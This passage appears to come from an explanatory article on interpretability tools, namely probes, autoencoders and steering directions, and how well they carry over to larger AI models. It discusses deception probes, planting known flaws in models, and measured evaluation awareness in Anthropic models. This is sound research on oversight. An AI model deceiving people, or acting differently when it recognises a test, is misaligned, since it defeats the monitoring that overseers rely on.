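Neither set of experiments covers a jump to a much more capable model. The biggest difference in size was about fourfold, and all the models were small by current standards. There is reason to expect worse results from a larger jump, because a translated autoencoder can only detect features that fit in the space of the smaller model's hidden state. Even a perfect translation would miss anything the larger model represents outside that space.

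Chen, Merullo and colleagues found that structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, usually transferred well, while features to do with meaning tended to transfer either well or not at all. They suggest that larger models may use much of their extra space for increasingly specific concepts. If so, an old tool would keep finding what the old and new models have in common, but miss the abilities and knowledge that make the new model worth inspecting.

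A translated tool is also hard to check in the cases where it would be most useful. Sadeghi and Becker could measure the loss because they knew which answers were true and which reviews were positive. To check an old deception probe on a more capable model, researchers would need examples in which they knew the model was deceiving someone, and with enough of those they could fit a new probe instead. Training a model to have a known flaw, as Hubinger recommends, would provide some examples, though planted deception may not look the same inside the model as deception that arises by itself.

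### What researchers keep when they refit

Refitting a tool is much quicker for people who have done it before. Much of the software works on new models with small changes, as do many of the choices that researchers once had to make by trial and error. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to read each model's hidden state at about 44% of its depth. They later checked ten depths and found that this layer's average probe score was within 0.004 of the best in all three models. The best probe setting was also about the same in each model when expressed relative to the model's variance, even though the raw variances differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

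Labelled data carries over only if the labels don't depend on the model. The same true and false answers could be used for all three models. But for a probe of whether a model can answer a question, Sadeghi and Becker had to collect new labels from each model's answers, because the questions that were too hard for one model overlapped only moderately with those that were too hard for another. Labels for dangerous behaviour will probably have the same problem, since a scenario that makes one model lie may not make its successor lie.

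Knowledge of pitfalls also seems to carry over. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects a concept is not the best one for steering, though researchers often use a good probe for both. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% as much effect as the difference between averages, with the same side effects on other text. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Researchers who know this can avoid the mistake on a new model, but they still have to find the best steering direction again each time.

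Refitting the tools for each model makes it harder to compare generations. Anthropic's figures for evaluation awareness depend on tools that read each model's internal state. If the tools for Mythos 5.2 were better than those for Opus 5.5, some of the rise from 36% to 43% could come from the tools. If they were worse, the real rise could be larger. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by giving both models the same sentence saying that they are in a test and checking that the tools detect it equally well.
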